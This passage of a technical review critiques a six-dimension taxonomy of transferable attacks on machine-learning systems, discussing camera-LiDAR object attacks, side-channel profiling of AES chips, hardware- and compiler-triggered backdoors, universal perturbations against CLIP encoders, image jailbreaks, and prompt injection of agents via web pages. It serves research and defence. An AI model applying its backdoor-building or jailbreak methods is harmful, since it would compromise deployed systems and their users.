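In the second attack, the attacker works on both camera images and LiDAR directly and knows all the parameters, so a weakness in one does not need to carry over to the other. Wang, Zhou and colleagues list it as cross-modality, but it does not meet their own definition, which requires an attack made on one kind of data to compromise a model trained on another. A researcher could test for transfer by choosing the shape using the camera network alone and checking whether the LiDAR network also missed it.

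The joint attack was very effective. Cao and colleagues placed simulated objects 7 metres ahead of the car in 100 real driving scenes. They counted a success only if both networks missed the object, in which case no fixed method of combining the two answers could have recovered it. The attack succeeded in every scene with the traffic cone and with a bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with a toy car, depending on the networks. Random changes of similar size made to the cone's surface succeeded in only 8%.

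The paper does measure transfer, but between models. It used two camera networks and two LiDAR networks, which make four combinations. Toy cars designed against one combination fooled the others about 75% of the time on average. Two thirds of the possible pairs of combinations share a network, so this average mixes attacks on two new networks with attacks on one new network and one the attacker had already used.

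The same caution applies to the physical tests, in which the team placed a small, altered 3D-printed cone at 20 positions on a miniature road. The cone went undetected at 18 positions with the camera and LiDAR networks it was designed for, and at 17 when the team changed only the LiDAR network. But the second pair of networks had detected a normal cone at only 16 positions, and they missed the altered one at 14 of those. A full-sized test on a real vehicle covered only LiDAR. The network missed an altered cube in 107 of 108 frames and detected a normal cube in 84 of 99.

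This attack also differs from signal injection, because the attacker changes only the object and sends nothing into the sensors.

### Robot policies

The newest tests involve vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and control a robot. Some of these models predict a series of separate tokens that stand for movements, while others generate a continuous movement. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) studies physical patches attached to objects that a robot handles, and whether weaknesses carry over between models that represent scenes and generate actions differently. The task and the kinds of input stay the same, but the model and the form of its output change.

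An attack on a model's visual representation is more likely to carry over to another task than one aimed at a particular output token. This fits the view in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), which deals mainly with transferable patches that disrupt how the model represents the robot visually. Such a patch is cross-model in the six-dimension scheme, even though the outputs of the models it transfers between may differ more than those of a detector and a segmentation model.

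For robots, an attack's success rate over individual movements also can't be compared with its success rate over completed attempts at a task. A patch may alter many movements without stopping the robot from picking up the cup, and one bad movement at the wrong moment may make it fail.

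## What does cross-hardware transfer mean?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use "cross-hardware transfer" for three forms of side-channel attack: profiling, non-profiling and signal injection. In many of their examples, the victim is not a trained model. The phrase suggests an attack on a model that still works when the model runs on a different chip, but they hardly cover the differences between the chips that run models. These differences can change a model's answer, and attackers can exploit them.

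### Learning how a chip leaks

A chip's power draw varies slightly with the numbers it is processing. Many profiling studies attack AES-128, a standard cipher with a secret key of 16 bytes. Early in the calculation, the chip combines a byte of the key with a byte of the message, looks up the result in a fixed table and stores the value it finds. If an attacker knows the message and can infer the stored value from the power draw, they can work backwards to the key byte. Each key byte has only 256 possible values and can be recovered separately, so the attacker has 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities to consider instead of 2¹²⁸.

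In a profiling attack, the attacker uses their own device, with keys and messages they know, to train a classifier that predicts the secret value from a recording of the power draw, called a trace. They then give the classifier traces from the victim's device. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) compares this to ordinary supervised learning, with the attack as the test. If the classifier is good enough, one trace from the victim's device can reveal the secret.

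The attacker uses machine learning as a tool, and the victim is usually a cipher. The attack transfers because of a shared component: two copies of a chip that run the same program leak information in similar ways. Gradient alignment can't explain this transfer because the cipher is not a machine learning model. Occasionally the victim is a model, as in an attack by Won and colleagues that Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe. Won and colleagues collected timing data on a device they owned and could then reconstruct a neural network on another device from a single query.

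### When the second device is slightly different

Two chips of the same type are never quite identical. In *X-DeepSCA*, Das, Golder and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of these differences on small microcontrollers running AES-128. They compared average traces from two units with the same key, then from one unit with two different key bytes. The traces differed more between units than between key bytes, so the signal the attacker wants is smaller than the variation between devices.

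The team trained a neural network to choose among the 256 possible values of one key byte. After training on 10,000 traces from one unit, it identified the byte on another unit from a single trace about 80% of the time. With 10,000 traces from each of four units, accuracy rose to about 99%, and with 50,000 from each it passed 99.9%. Using four units instead of one also quadrupled the training data, so the variety of devices may not explain all of the first improvement.

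An attacker can make up for an accuracy of 80% by recording several traces and taking the most frequent answer, but only if the right value comes up more often than any single wrong one. For some key bytes, the network trained on one unit gave a particular wrong value about as often as the right one, so collecting more traces would not have helped. Training on four units made such errors much rarer, and Das and colleagues calculated that ten traces would then be enough for a success rate above 99.9%.

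*Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, called the accuracy of such an attack without preparing the traces "very optimistic". The original study used traces that were already aligned in time, and the follow-up added a step to correct misaligned ones. Electromagnetic signals are harder to use because they vary more between devices than power traces do. *EM-X-DL* (2020) still reached over 90% accuracy across devices by averaging traces and choosing the training devices carefully.

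### Portability

Side-channel researchers call this problem portability. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) define it to include every uncontrolled difference between the attacker's set-up and the victim's, such as manufacturing variations and how the attacker takes measurements. They point out that most earlier studies had trained and tested on a single device, which hides the problem.

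They used four copies of one microcontroller and three keys, and counted how many traces the attacker needed from the victim's device before the classifier ranked the correct key byte first. The table gives approximate results for the best classifiers.

| Device attacked | Key attacked | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Same as in training | 3 |
| Same as in training | Different | 3 |
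| Different | Same as in training | 7 |
| Different | Different | Just over 60 |

A real attacker normally faces the last case, which takes about twenty times as many traces as the test that most studies had reported. Earlier studies therefore overestimated the attack's efficiency, but 60 traces is still few enough that these unprotected chips are not safe.

The main cause was overfitting. As training continued, the classifier kept improving on new traces from the training board but hardly improved on traces from another board. An attacker who checks progress only on their own device therefore can't tell when to stop. Bhasin and colleagues proposed mixing traces from at least two devices in both the training data and the data used to check progress. In the best cases, this cut the number of traces needed from over 20 to two. According to the abstract, the method completely removes the effect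 of portability, but in one of the three tests the improvement was much smaller.

These experiments probably understate the difficulty. The team chose an old chip design that varies little between copies, and the chips had no protection against side-channel attacks. In earlier work the team cites, an attack on a wireless keyboard succeeded 100% of the time on the keyboard used for training and 28% of the time on another.

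The source and target can also differ when the device stays the same. In one experiment, researchers measured electromagnetic signals from one board three times, returning the probe to nearly the same place each time. When they trained on 40,000 traces from one placement and attacked another, most attacks failed to find the key byte within 20 traces. With 10,000 training traces, only one failed. The extra data seems to have made the classifier fit one probe placement too closely.

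Training on several devices assumes that the attacker can get them. Wu, Won and colleagues (2024) warn in *Ablation Analysis for Multi-Device Deep Learning-Based Physical Side-Channel Analysis* that this may be difficult. Another option is to train on one device and fine-tune the classifier on a relatively small number of traces from the victim's device. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) describes a case in which fine-tuning took less than a third of the 100,000 traces needed to train from scratch. However, the attacker must be able to record known operations on the victim's device, so the attack is partly developed on the target itself.

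### Non-profiling attacks and covert channels

A non-profiling attack usually means one without a practice device. The attacker records the victim's power draw and looks for the key that best explains it. The thesis *Advanced Em/Power Side-Channel Attacks and Low-Overhead Circuit-Level Countermeasures* describes such attacks as direct attacks on a single device.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the term more broadly and include covert channels, which pass information through something not designed for communication, such as the amount of traffic on a shared connection. In one of their examples, Giechaskiel and colleagues used reprogrammable chips to monitor traffic on a connection inside a data centre's computers. They could infer what other users were doing and, from observations over hours or days, how people used the data centre. In another example, a feature of recent Intel processors that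 fetches data in advance operates across processor cores, so a program on one core can exploit it to learn secrets from another, including private encryption keys.

In both examples, information moves from one component to another, but the attacker doesn't build anything on one system for use against another. The spying program has to share a connection or a processor with its victim.

The survey also puts inferring keystrokes from video in this group. The camera and the keyboard are different devices, but the attacker uses the camera only to take measurements. If anything transfers here, it transfers between people, because the software must work on new typists and in new settings.

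### Sound and electromagnetic interference

In signal injection, the attacker sends a signal into the device instead of reading one from it. Ji and colleagues used sound to blur a camera's picture. They tuned the sound by trial and error, choosing each trial based on earlier results, so they did not need the object detector's parameters. Jiang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to create glitches in a camera's picture, glitches whose position, width and number they could control.

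Wang, Zhou and colleagues say in their survey that the electromagnetic attack transfers to various cameras and object detectors, but they give no success rates for either. The two kinds of transfer need separate tests. If an image corrupted by the attack also fools a second detector, that is cross-model transfer, and it would work the same way if the attacker had edited the image on a computer. To test transfer between cameras, a researcher would tune the signal on one camera and use it unchanged on another. If the attacker has to retune the signal for each camera, only the method transfers.

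Two other attacks in this group fit the definition of signal injection less well. In one, the attackers mounted small bulbs on a board to hide pedestrians from infrared detectors. They improved transfer by lowering the scores of several detectors at once, as Liu and colleagues did with image classifiers, so they were aiming for transfer between models. The other attack, GhostTalk, uses a doctored charging cable to send voice commands to a phone. The phone treats the cable as an earphone, so the attack reuses a shared component and requires no knowledge of the particular victim.

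### The same model on different chips

A model's parameters do not fully determine its answers. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate this with an imaginary computer that keeps only one significant digit:

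(7 + 4) − 5 = 10 − 5 = 5, because 11 rounds to 10

7 + (4 − 5) = 7 − 1 = 6

Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network performs millions of such steps, and different chips group them differently. When Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 computer set-ups, the same model and image produced up to 26 different sets of output scores.

On ordinary processors, the differences came mainly from how many numbers a chip handles at once and how it divides the work among its cores. Graphics processors (GPUs) can use several methods for the main calculation in an image network, and the software chooses one by running a quick speed test. The result of that test depends on what else the computer is doing, so even a single GPU can give different outputs for the same image. In one experiment, 33 runs on one GPU produced four different outputs.

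These differences rarely change the label. Suppose that a model's highest score on one device exceeds its second highest by a margin m, and that moving to another device changes the gap between them by e. The second label can overtake the first only if

|e| > m.

If the scores are 3.2 and 1.1, the margin is 2.1, and a change of a millionth does not affect the label. An attacker therefore looks for an input with a margin close to zero, which Schlögl and colleagues call a boundary sample. In their example, the model labels an ordinary picture "shirt" with about 98.7% confidence on three processors. For a boundary sample, the confidence is almost exactly 50%, and the label is still "shirt" on two Intel processors but "coat" on an AMD processor.

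Tests without an attacker give mixed results on how much this matters. In text classifiers, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that changing the software that performs the calculations altered the scores but not the labels in the cases tested. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes an object detector whose internal numbers differed by at most 0.00001 between processors, which was enough to reorder its candidate boxes and change which ones it chose. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) points out that an overall score can hide changes, because a language model can get the same score under two software systems while answering different questions correctly.

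### Attacks that depend on the chip

An attacker can create a near-tie by changing either the input or the model. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) changes the input. The model labels these "Chimera examples" differently depending on which mathematics library performs the calculations. In an illustration from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the same image is labeled "cat" with Intel's library and "dog" with Nvidia's.

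*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. It considers a victim who tests a downloaded model on one kind of GPU and then deploys it on another. The attacker picks an image and trains the model until its two highest scores for that image almost tie. The attacker then tries many slightly different versions of the model until one gives different predictions for the image on the two GPUs, so the trigger is the GPU rather than anything in the image.

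The team tested three image classifiers on five Nvidia GPU set-ups, making 100 attempts for each pair of set-ups, each with a new target image. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced a working backdoor. At 32-bit precision, it averaged 94% or more for every pair except one, whose set-ups used the same chip and produced bit-for-bit identical results with one of the classifiers. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

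A backdoor that is active on one GPU and dormant on all the others was harder to build. Attempts succeeded 90% to 99% of the time for most combinations of model and GPU, but only 64% to 69% of the time when the vision transformer ViT had to fail on one of three particular GPUs. Each backdoor also affects very few images. The success rate fell as the number of target images grew. It stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack became ineffective with larger sets.

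Small changes in how the victim runs the model can also break the attack. When the victim used lower-precision arithmetic for part of the calculation, the success rate fell to between 10% and 25%, depending on the model. Processing several copies of the image together sometimes removed the backdoor and sometimes made almost no difference. After one more training step on clean data, about 6% of the backdoors still worked in ViT and almost none did in the other two models.

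All five set-ups used data-centre or workstation GPUs from one manufacturer, so the experiment does not cover phones or other small devices. The team chose a single manufacturer so that software differences would not affect the results. Using different manufacturers' software would add further numerical differences, which they expect would give attackers more to exploit.

### Changes made before deployment

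Developers often convert a model before deploying it. One such conversion, quantisation, stores the model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. If parameters between −1 and 1 can take only 256 evenly spaced values, rounding can change each one by up to about 0.004. This change is thousands of times larger than the differences of a millionth or less from reordering calculations, so it gives an attacker more room to hide a behaviour that appears only after rounding. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues cite backdoors of this kind by Hong and colleagues (2021) and Ma and colleagues (2023).

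A change in numerical precision can activate hidden behaviour without changing the stored parameters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) built some networks that misbehave only in 32-bit arithmetic and others that misbehave only in 64-bit. Other networks respond to the order of the calculations, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together. A mathematical proof that a network is safe may therefore not hold for the deployed system if it ignores these details.

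Compilation translates a model into faster code for a particular chip, often by merging several steps into one. For example, a compiler might replace 0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are mathematically equal, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.19999999999999998. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compared models before and after compilation with three widely used compilers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. The outputs always differed, by less than a millionth, but the labels matched on all 100 test images in every comparison.

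The team then built models with a backdoor that stays dormant until someone compiles them. They split the network at one layer and used that layer to magnify the tiny numerical difference, so that the second half received very different numbers after compilation. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the attack succeeded on every input with the trigger, while clean inputs kept their labels. The compilers were official, unmodified versions.

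Chen, Peng and colleagues also looked for "natural triggers" in 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found them in 31. The team searched for inputs with nearly tied scores, then removed the parts of those inputs that did not matter. We should expect near-ties wherever a classifier switches from one label to another. The result therefore shows that compilation can change labels in popular models, but not that the 31 models contain backdoors in the usual sense or how often labels change in ordinary use.

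### Which of these attacks transfer?

An attack counts as transferring between devices only if it is made on one device and succeeds on another without being remade there. This is the test used in the table.

| Attack | Made on | Used against | Transfer between devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling | A device the attacker owns | Another device of the same type | Yes |
| Direct side-channel attack or covert channel | The victim's system | The same system | No |
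| Signal injection, retuned each time | Each camera in turn | The same camera | No |
| Signal injection, same signal reused | One camera | Another camera | Yes, if it works |
| Chimera example or hardware-triggered backdoor | Two or more known systems | The same systems | No |
| Backdoor activated by compilation | One compiler and chip | Another compiler or chip | Yes, if the chip changes and it still works |
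| Ordinary adversarial example | The attacker's chip | The same model on the victim's chip | Yes, if it works |

Hardware-triggered backdoors are almost the reverse of transfer, because the attack must fail on one device to stay hidden there. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that their compilation-activated backdoors transferred between compilers and between hardware configurations. If only the compiler changes, the transfer is between pieces of software, and the six-dimension scheme has no category for that.

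Wang, Zhou and colleagues do not include the last row among their cross-hardware attacks, though it is perhaps what most readers would expect the term to mean. This kind of transfer should usually be easy. An adversarial example that gives the wrong label a clear lead will still work despite a numerical difference of a millionth, but one that barely crosses the decision boundary might not. Quantisation could defeat stronger examples too, because it changes the model itself.

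## Where do the categories overlap, and what do they leave out?

Many attacks fit more than one of the six categories in Wang, Zhou and colleagues' scheme, and some fit none. Security researchers had similar trouble in the 1990s, when organisations that handled computer break-ins could not combine their records because each used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff tried to fix this in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), and began by asking what a good classification needs.

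### The tests of a taxonomy

They listed six properties that a taxonomy should have. Its categories should not overlap and should together cover every case. The definitions should be clear, and different people should classify the same case the same way. The scheme should also seem natural enough for others to adopt, and it should teach people something about the subject.

Simple lists of attack types fail most of these tests. For example, a virus may contain a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage when some condition is met), so the categories overlap in a list that includes both. Better definitions would not prevent this, because attackers combine methods, and one attack would still belong in several categories.

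Howard and Longstaff's solution was to describe every attack in five parts: the tool used, the vulnerability it exploits, the action this allows, the target of that action, and the unauthorised result. Each part has its own short list of options. For example, the target can be an account or a network, and the result can be theft of resources or denial of service. The five lists contain only 34 terms but allow 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 descriptions, though some of these make no sense. A year earlier, *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions* (Lindqvist and Jonsson, 1997) had classified intrusions by both technique and result, and introduced the concept of a "dimension".

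These schemes replace classes with facets. A case belongs to exactly one class, just as a library book has one place on the shelves. A facet is a separate question about each case, just as a catalogue lists each book's author, language and year. Overlap is a fault in classes but not in facets, since a book can be both in French and from 1950. If the six dimensions of transfer are yes-or-no facets, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of answers, or 63 without the one in which every answer is no.

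Organisations that deal with security incidents still differ on whether an incident can belong to more than one category. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy* allows an incident to have several classifications, while Europol's *Common Taxonomy for Law Enforcement and CSIRTs* lists mutually exclusive categories as a good practice. Exclusive categories make statistics simpler, because the category totals add up to the number of incidents.

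### Are the six dimensions classes or facets?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the categories both as facets, several of which can apply to one attack, and as exclusive classes. They call an attack transferable if the new target differs from the first in its inputs, domain, modality, model, task or hardware. This definition suits facets because a target can differ in several of these ways. But they discuss most attacks under one heading, and their table of attack methods gives nearly every attack a single label, though one entry has two, cross-model and cross-instance.

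Some of the survey's dimensions overlap by definition. A cross-domain attack must compromise "another model" trained on a different domain, and a cross-modality attack must compromise another model trained on a different modality. Any attack that meets either definition is therefore also a case of cross-model transfer.

This is not a problem for facets, but it reduces the number of possible combinations. If the model changes, each of the other five answers can be yes or no, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the model stays the same, the answers for domain and modality must be no, and the other three give 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty combinations. The definitions therefore allow 39 combinations rather than 63. A count of cross-model attacks should also include every cross-domain and cross-modality attack, although the survey's headings do not show this.

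### Conflicting labels

The labels are also applied inconsistently, even within the survey. In 2019, Wei and colleagues (in a separate paper from the one on images and video) trained a network to produce images that fool object detectors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues discuss this as a cross-task attack but list it as cross-instance in their methods table. Neither label fits well. The two "tasks" are two detector designs, one that proposes regions of the image and then labels them, and one that predicts the boxes directly. Both find objects and draw boxes around them, so cross-model would probably be the best label.

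The survey labels the word triggers by Wallace and colleagues cross-instance in its discussion but cross-model in its table. It does the same with the universal perturbations that another team built from artificial jigsaw-like images. Both labels can be correct here, since one trigger may work on new texts and on new models.

The survey classifies one attack, in which Zolfi and colleagues put a patterned patch on a camera lens, in three ways. The table of definitions lists it as cross-instance transfer, and the discussion lists it as cross-model transfer. The survey also cites it as evidence that attackers can use cross-modality transfer against both vision and LiDAR, although the survey's description of the attack mentions only cameras.

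Some labels contradict information in the same row. PhoneyTalker, an attack on systems that recognise speakers by their voices, is labelled cross-instance, which is defined as transfer within one dataset. But the row lists LibriSpeech as the source dataset and VoxCeleb1 as the target, and the text describes transfer to models the attackers had not seen.

Backdoored encoders all spread in the same way but appear under two headings. The survey lists attacks on image encoders as cross-model, but lists BadPre and a similar attack on graph neural networks as cross-task. The heading seems to depend on which aspect of the attack the survey emphasises.

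The survey classes all model inversion as cross-domain, which groups together attacks with little in common. Zhang and Huang studied attackers whose own images come from a different distribution from the private images they want to reconstruct, so the domain changes. Hao and colleagues showed that skip connections, which are shortcuts between a network's layers, make reconstruction easier. Their finding is about model design and involves no change of domain.

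The survey's definition of cross-domain transfer is unclear about what counts as the same task. The introduction requires "the same task", but the example in the table goes from ImageNet, which has 1,000 general labels, to a collection of 102 kinds of flower. These are the same task only if "task" means classifying images in general, rather than choosing from a particular set of labels.

One could reply that a survey's headings only need to help readers find papers. Someone looking for universal triggers will find them under cross-instance, and mentioning a second use in a table does no harm. The table may also describe just one experiment, since the row for the triggers names a specific language model as the target. Howard and Longstaff similarly say that any taxonomy is "an approximation of reality" and should be expected to fail some of the tests.

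This is a good defence of the survey as a reading guide. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues also say that their taxonomy "systematically captures" how attacks transfer, and they call for standard benchmarks across its dimensions. Two laboratories using such a benchmark would need to agree on which dimensions a test covers. Allowing several labels per attack would settle the case of the word triggers but not the flower example, where people would still have to agree on what a task is.

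### Coding five attacks

To make the answers easier to check, the table below uses stricter rules and codes only one test of each attack, not everything the attack might do. The input counts as changed if the attacker did not use it to make the attack. The domain counts as changed if the target model was trained on a different dataset, and the model counts as changed if its parameters differ. The task counts as changed if the kind of output differs, and the hardware counts as changed if the attacker made the attack on one device and used it on another.

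| Attack and test | Survey's heading | Input | Domain | Modality | Model | Task | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbation, on new images and the same network | Cross-instance | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wei, Chen and colleagues' attack from image classifiers to video classifiers | Cross-modality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
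| BadPre, on models fine-tuned for new tasks | Cross-task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cao and colleagues' altered cone on a miniature road, with the camera and LiDAR networks it was designed for | Cross-modality | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Das and colleagues' power-draw attack, on another copy of the chip | Cross-hardware | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

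The survey puts the cone and the universal perturbation under different headings, although the answers for both are identical. The cone was designed to fool both sensors from the start, so only the views of it were new. BadPre's heading mentions only one of the four things that the attack changes.

Some answers depend on how the scheme defines its terms. The image and video classifiers both return one label, so the task counts as unchanged. If a task were defined by its set of labels, it would count as changed, because the video models name actions. The power-draw attack is harder to code because its victim is a cipher, which has no training data and has not learned a task. Four of the six questions do not apply to it, so a yes-or-no scheme also needs a "not applicable" answer.

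Labeling an attack as cross-domain also doesn't show how different the two domains are. Moving from ImageNet to flowers and moving from chest X-rays to ImageNet both change the domain, but Naseer and colleagues found that attacks across a gap as wide as the second were little more effective than random noise on some networks.

### One perturbation across four dimensions

An attack can be designed to transfer across several dimensions at once. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) claim to have made a single perturbation that transfers across data, domains, models and tasks, a property they call "super transferability". They attacked CLIP-style image encoders, which many vision-language models contain.

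The perturbation changes each colour value by at most 12 steps out of 255. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers. The attack makes the altered image's list as different as possible from the original image's list, on average over many ImageNet photographs. It needs no labels and works on encoders with different architectures.

The team used 16, 32 or 64 surrogate encoders. Running all of them at every step would be slow, so the method picks a quarter of them each time. It gives each encoder i the score

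R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i),

and picks the encoders with the highest scores. R_i is a running average of how well the encoder has resisted the perturbation, n_i is the number of times the method has picked it, and n is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that are hard to fool, and the second favours those that the method has seldom tried.

The scoring rule matters less than the number of surrogates. In image classification, one surrogate gave an average success rate of 48.4%, and 16 gave 69.2%. Picking from the 16 at random still gave 66.9%, so most of the improvement came from variety. Adding more surrogates helped less and less, with 32 giving 73.6% and 64 giving 75.6%. The best earlier universal attack reached 51.6%.

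Huang and colleagues tested the perturbation on four vision-language models and nine CLIP encoders that they had not used as surrogates. The success rate is the share of its original score that the target loses. The table groups the results for 64 surrogates by what had changed since the attackers made the perturbation.

| What changed | Test | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images and model | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 63.4% |
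| Images, model and image collection | Classifying images from seven other collections | 77.4% |
| Images, model, image collection and task | Captioning images and answering questions about them | 38.1% |

Changing the image collection did not weaken the attack on average, but this may be due more to the collections than to the perturbation. An earlier universal attack that Weng and colleagues designed for ordinary image classifiers had a success rate of 93.4% on CIFAR-100 but only 30.9% on ImageNet. Some collections seem easy for almost any strong universal attack to disrupt, and the main comparison does not include random noise.

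Results on the new tasks vary widely around the average. On one set of questions about photographs, the perturbation lowered BLIP2's score by 67.3% but MiniGPT-4's by only 4.0%, less than the 8.7% that an older attack achieved. Captioning and question answering also use different scores, so the fall from 77.4% to 38.1% does not isolate the effect of changing the task. The results support the claim that one perturbation can cross all four dimensions, but not that it does so reliably on every model.

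Huang and colleagues also use "domain" differently from Wang, Zhou and colleagues, whose six-dimension scheme uses it for the data that the target model learned from. Huang and colleagues use it for the collection that the attacked images come from. A CLIP encoder can classify images from a new collection without further training, so the encoder stays the same in all eight classification tests. A perturbation made on one collection and used on another against the same encoder would be cross-domain for Huang and colleagues. It would not be cross-domain in the six-dimension scheme, because the target model is the same, and it would not be cross-instance under the definition that requires a single dataset.

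The two groups would also disagree about whether a fine-tuned encoder counts as a different model. AdvCLIP, an earlier universal attack, assumes that the attacker has the original encoder but not the version that a developer has fine-tuned. Huang and colleagues compare twelve attacks in a table of facets, and mark AdvCLIP as white-box and not cross-model because the attacker can see the original encoder. Wang, Zhou and colleagues would classify it as cross-model, since they have a subcategory for this situation called pretraining-based cross-model transfer.

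### What changed and why the attack still worked

The six dimensions describe how the source and target differ, but not why the attack still worked despite the difference. There are at least three possible reasons.

An attack can transfer for three reasons. The first is learned similarity between separately trained models, and the second is a flawed component that the source and target share. The third is joint optimisation, in which the attacker tunes one attack to several targets at once, so it works on all of them even if they have no weakness in common.

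Each of these reasons occurs under several headings. In the table, a dash marks a combination without a clear example.

| Heading | Learned similarity | Shared component | Joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | An image altered on one classifier fools another | A backdoor in an image encoder survives in models built on it | An image jailbreaks all eight models it was made on |
| Cross-task | An attack on an image classifier's middle layer also disrupts object detectors | A disguised image misleads every model that uses the same scaler | One perturbation attacks both CLIP and a detector built from it |
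| Cross-modality | An attack made with image classifiers fools video classifiers | – | An object hides from both camera and LiDAR networks |
| Cross-hardware | – | Two copies of a chip leak information in similar ways | A board of small bulbs lowers the scores of several infrared detectors |

Researchers can often tell these reasons apart by testing more targets. If the attack fails when they replace one component, that component was probably responsible. If it works on a separately trained model with no parts in common, learned similarity is the better explanation. If it works only on the targets it was optimised against, joint optimisation fully explains the result and nothing has transferred. This was true of the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues made using groups of eight models.

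An attack can also transfer for several reasons at once. X-Transfer uses joint optimisation on up to 64 encoders, but its success on nine others must have a further cause. That cause is probably learned similarity, partly because the encoders were trained on similar data. One of the nine targets and one of the surrogates that the method picked most often were both trained on the MetaCLIP collection of images and captions. Huang and colleagues also found that encoders trained on aerial or satellite images produced perturbations that look like such images, which suggests that the training data shapes the weakness. Recording only that an attack transfers across models would leave out the fact that the target and a surrogate had the same training data.

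### Missing dimensions

The scheme doesn't account for changes to a model over time. A company may update the model behind a service without changing its name, and an attacker may want to know whether last month's attack still works. The new version has different parameters, so the scheme counts this as cross-model transfer, the same as moving to another company's model. But the two kinds of transfer can behave very differently. BadPre survived fine-tuning on new tasks, whereas almost all of the hardware-triggered backdoors stopped working after one more training step.

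*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) organises attacks by the stage at which they happen: before training, during training, after training, at deployment or when the model is in use. For example, an attacker can change a model's stored parameters after training or flip individual bits in them at deployment. The scheme is not about transfer, but it includes the stage of the attack, which the six dimensions leave out. Stage matters because a backdoor planted before a developer trains the model has to survive that training, while an altered image only has to work on the finished model.

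The categories also leave out transfer between languages. Suppose an attacker writes a jailbreak in English and it still works after translation into Swahili. Both versions are text, and the model and the task are the same. Even if each language counts as a domain, this doesn't fit the survey's definition of cross-domain transfer, which requires another model trained on the new domain, because a multilingual model handles both languages. Cross-instance is the closest remaining category, but it wouldn't distinguish a translation from any other new sentence.

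The dimensions also leave out the software around an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools for actions such as opening web pages or sending email. Two agents may use the same model on the same kind of chip but have different instructions, tools and permissions. An instruction hidden in a web page might control one agent and not the other, even though all six answers would be no. Compilers and mathematics libraries raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recognise that real systems also include parts such as sensors, preprocessing and later decision-making, but their categories cover only some of these.

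They also write that many attacks that transfer well between models in digital tests are "very difficult to transfer to the physical domain". Moving from digital to physical is a change between source and target in the ordinary sense, yet it has no category of its own. The survey spreads physical attacks over several headings, including cross-instance, cross-model, cross-modality and cross-hardware, none of which shows whether an attack has moved from a computer file to a printed object.

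Adding a yes-or-no facet for each of these four gaps would give ten facets and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations, and researchers would soon find an eleventh facet to add. An "other" category would not help much. Howard and Longstaff criticised an earlier scheme for using such categories, because they suggest that the list is incomplete. It would be more useful for researchers to describe the source and target of each test in full, including the model version, training data, language, surrounding software and device. Other people could then classify the test under a new facet without repeating it.

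## What if transfer is classified by what the attacker does not know?

The six dimensions assume full information about both source and target, which an attacker rarely has. A rival approach, used by the FAIL and DUMB schemes, sorts cases by mismatch, which is any difference between the attacker's surrogate set-up and the victim's real one.

### The four dimensions of FAIL

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker by four dimensions, whose initials give the scheme its name:

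- **Features:** which of the input properties used by the target the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the target's learning technique, architecture and parameters.
- **Instances:** which of the target's training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

For example, a company that sells a malware detector may use a well-known architecture but train it on private data from customers' computers. Outsiders can work out some of the detector's features, such as the system functions a program calls, but not others, such as a reputation score the company calculates itself.

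Leverage describes what the attacker can control, while the other three dimensions describe what the attacker knows. One system in the study uses tweets and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases, however well they understand the system. An earlier scheme covered features, training set and classifier, but not leverage.

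Suciu and colleagues also used FAIL to look for unstated assumptions in earlier papers. For each dimension, they asked whether the paper specified the attacker's limits and whether its experiments tested them. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, stated that their evasion attack needs the whole model but did not discuss which features the attacker knows. Black-box studies often varied only the algorithm, whereas security companies tend to protect their detectors by keeping features secret.

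### FAIL applied to altered digits

The first experiment used JSMA, a targeted evasion attack that changes the pixels that most favour the chosen label. The target was a small network that classified 98.95% of MNIST digits correctly. Suciu and colleagues made 100 attempts under each set of conditions.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the attacker's model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
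| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
| The outer 3 pixels on each side of the images | 86% | 7% |
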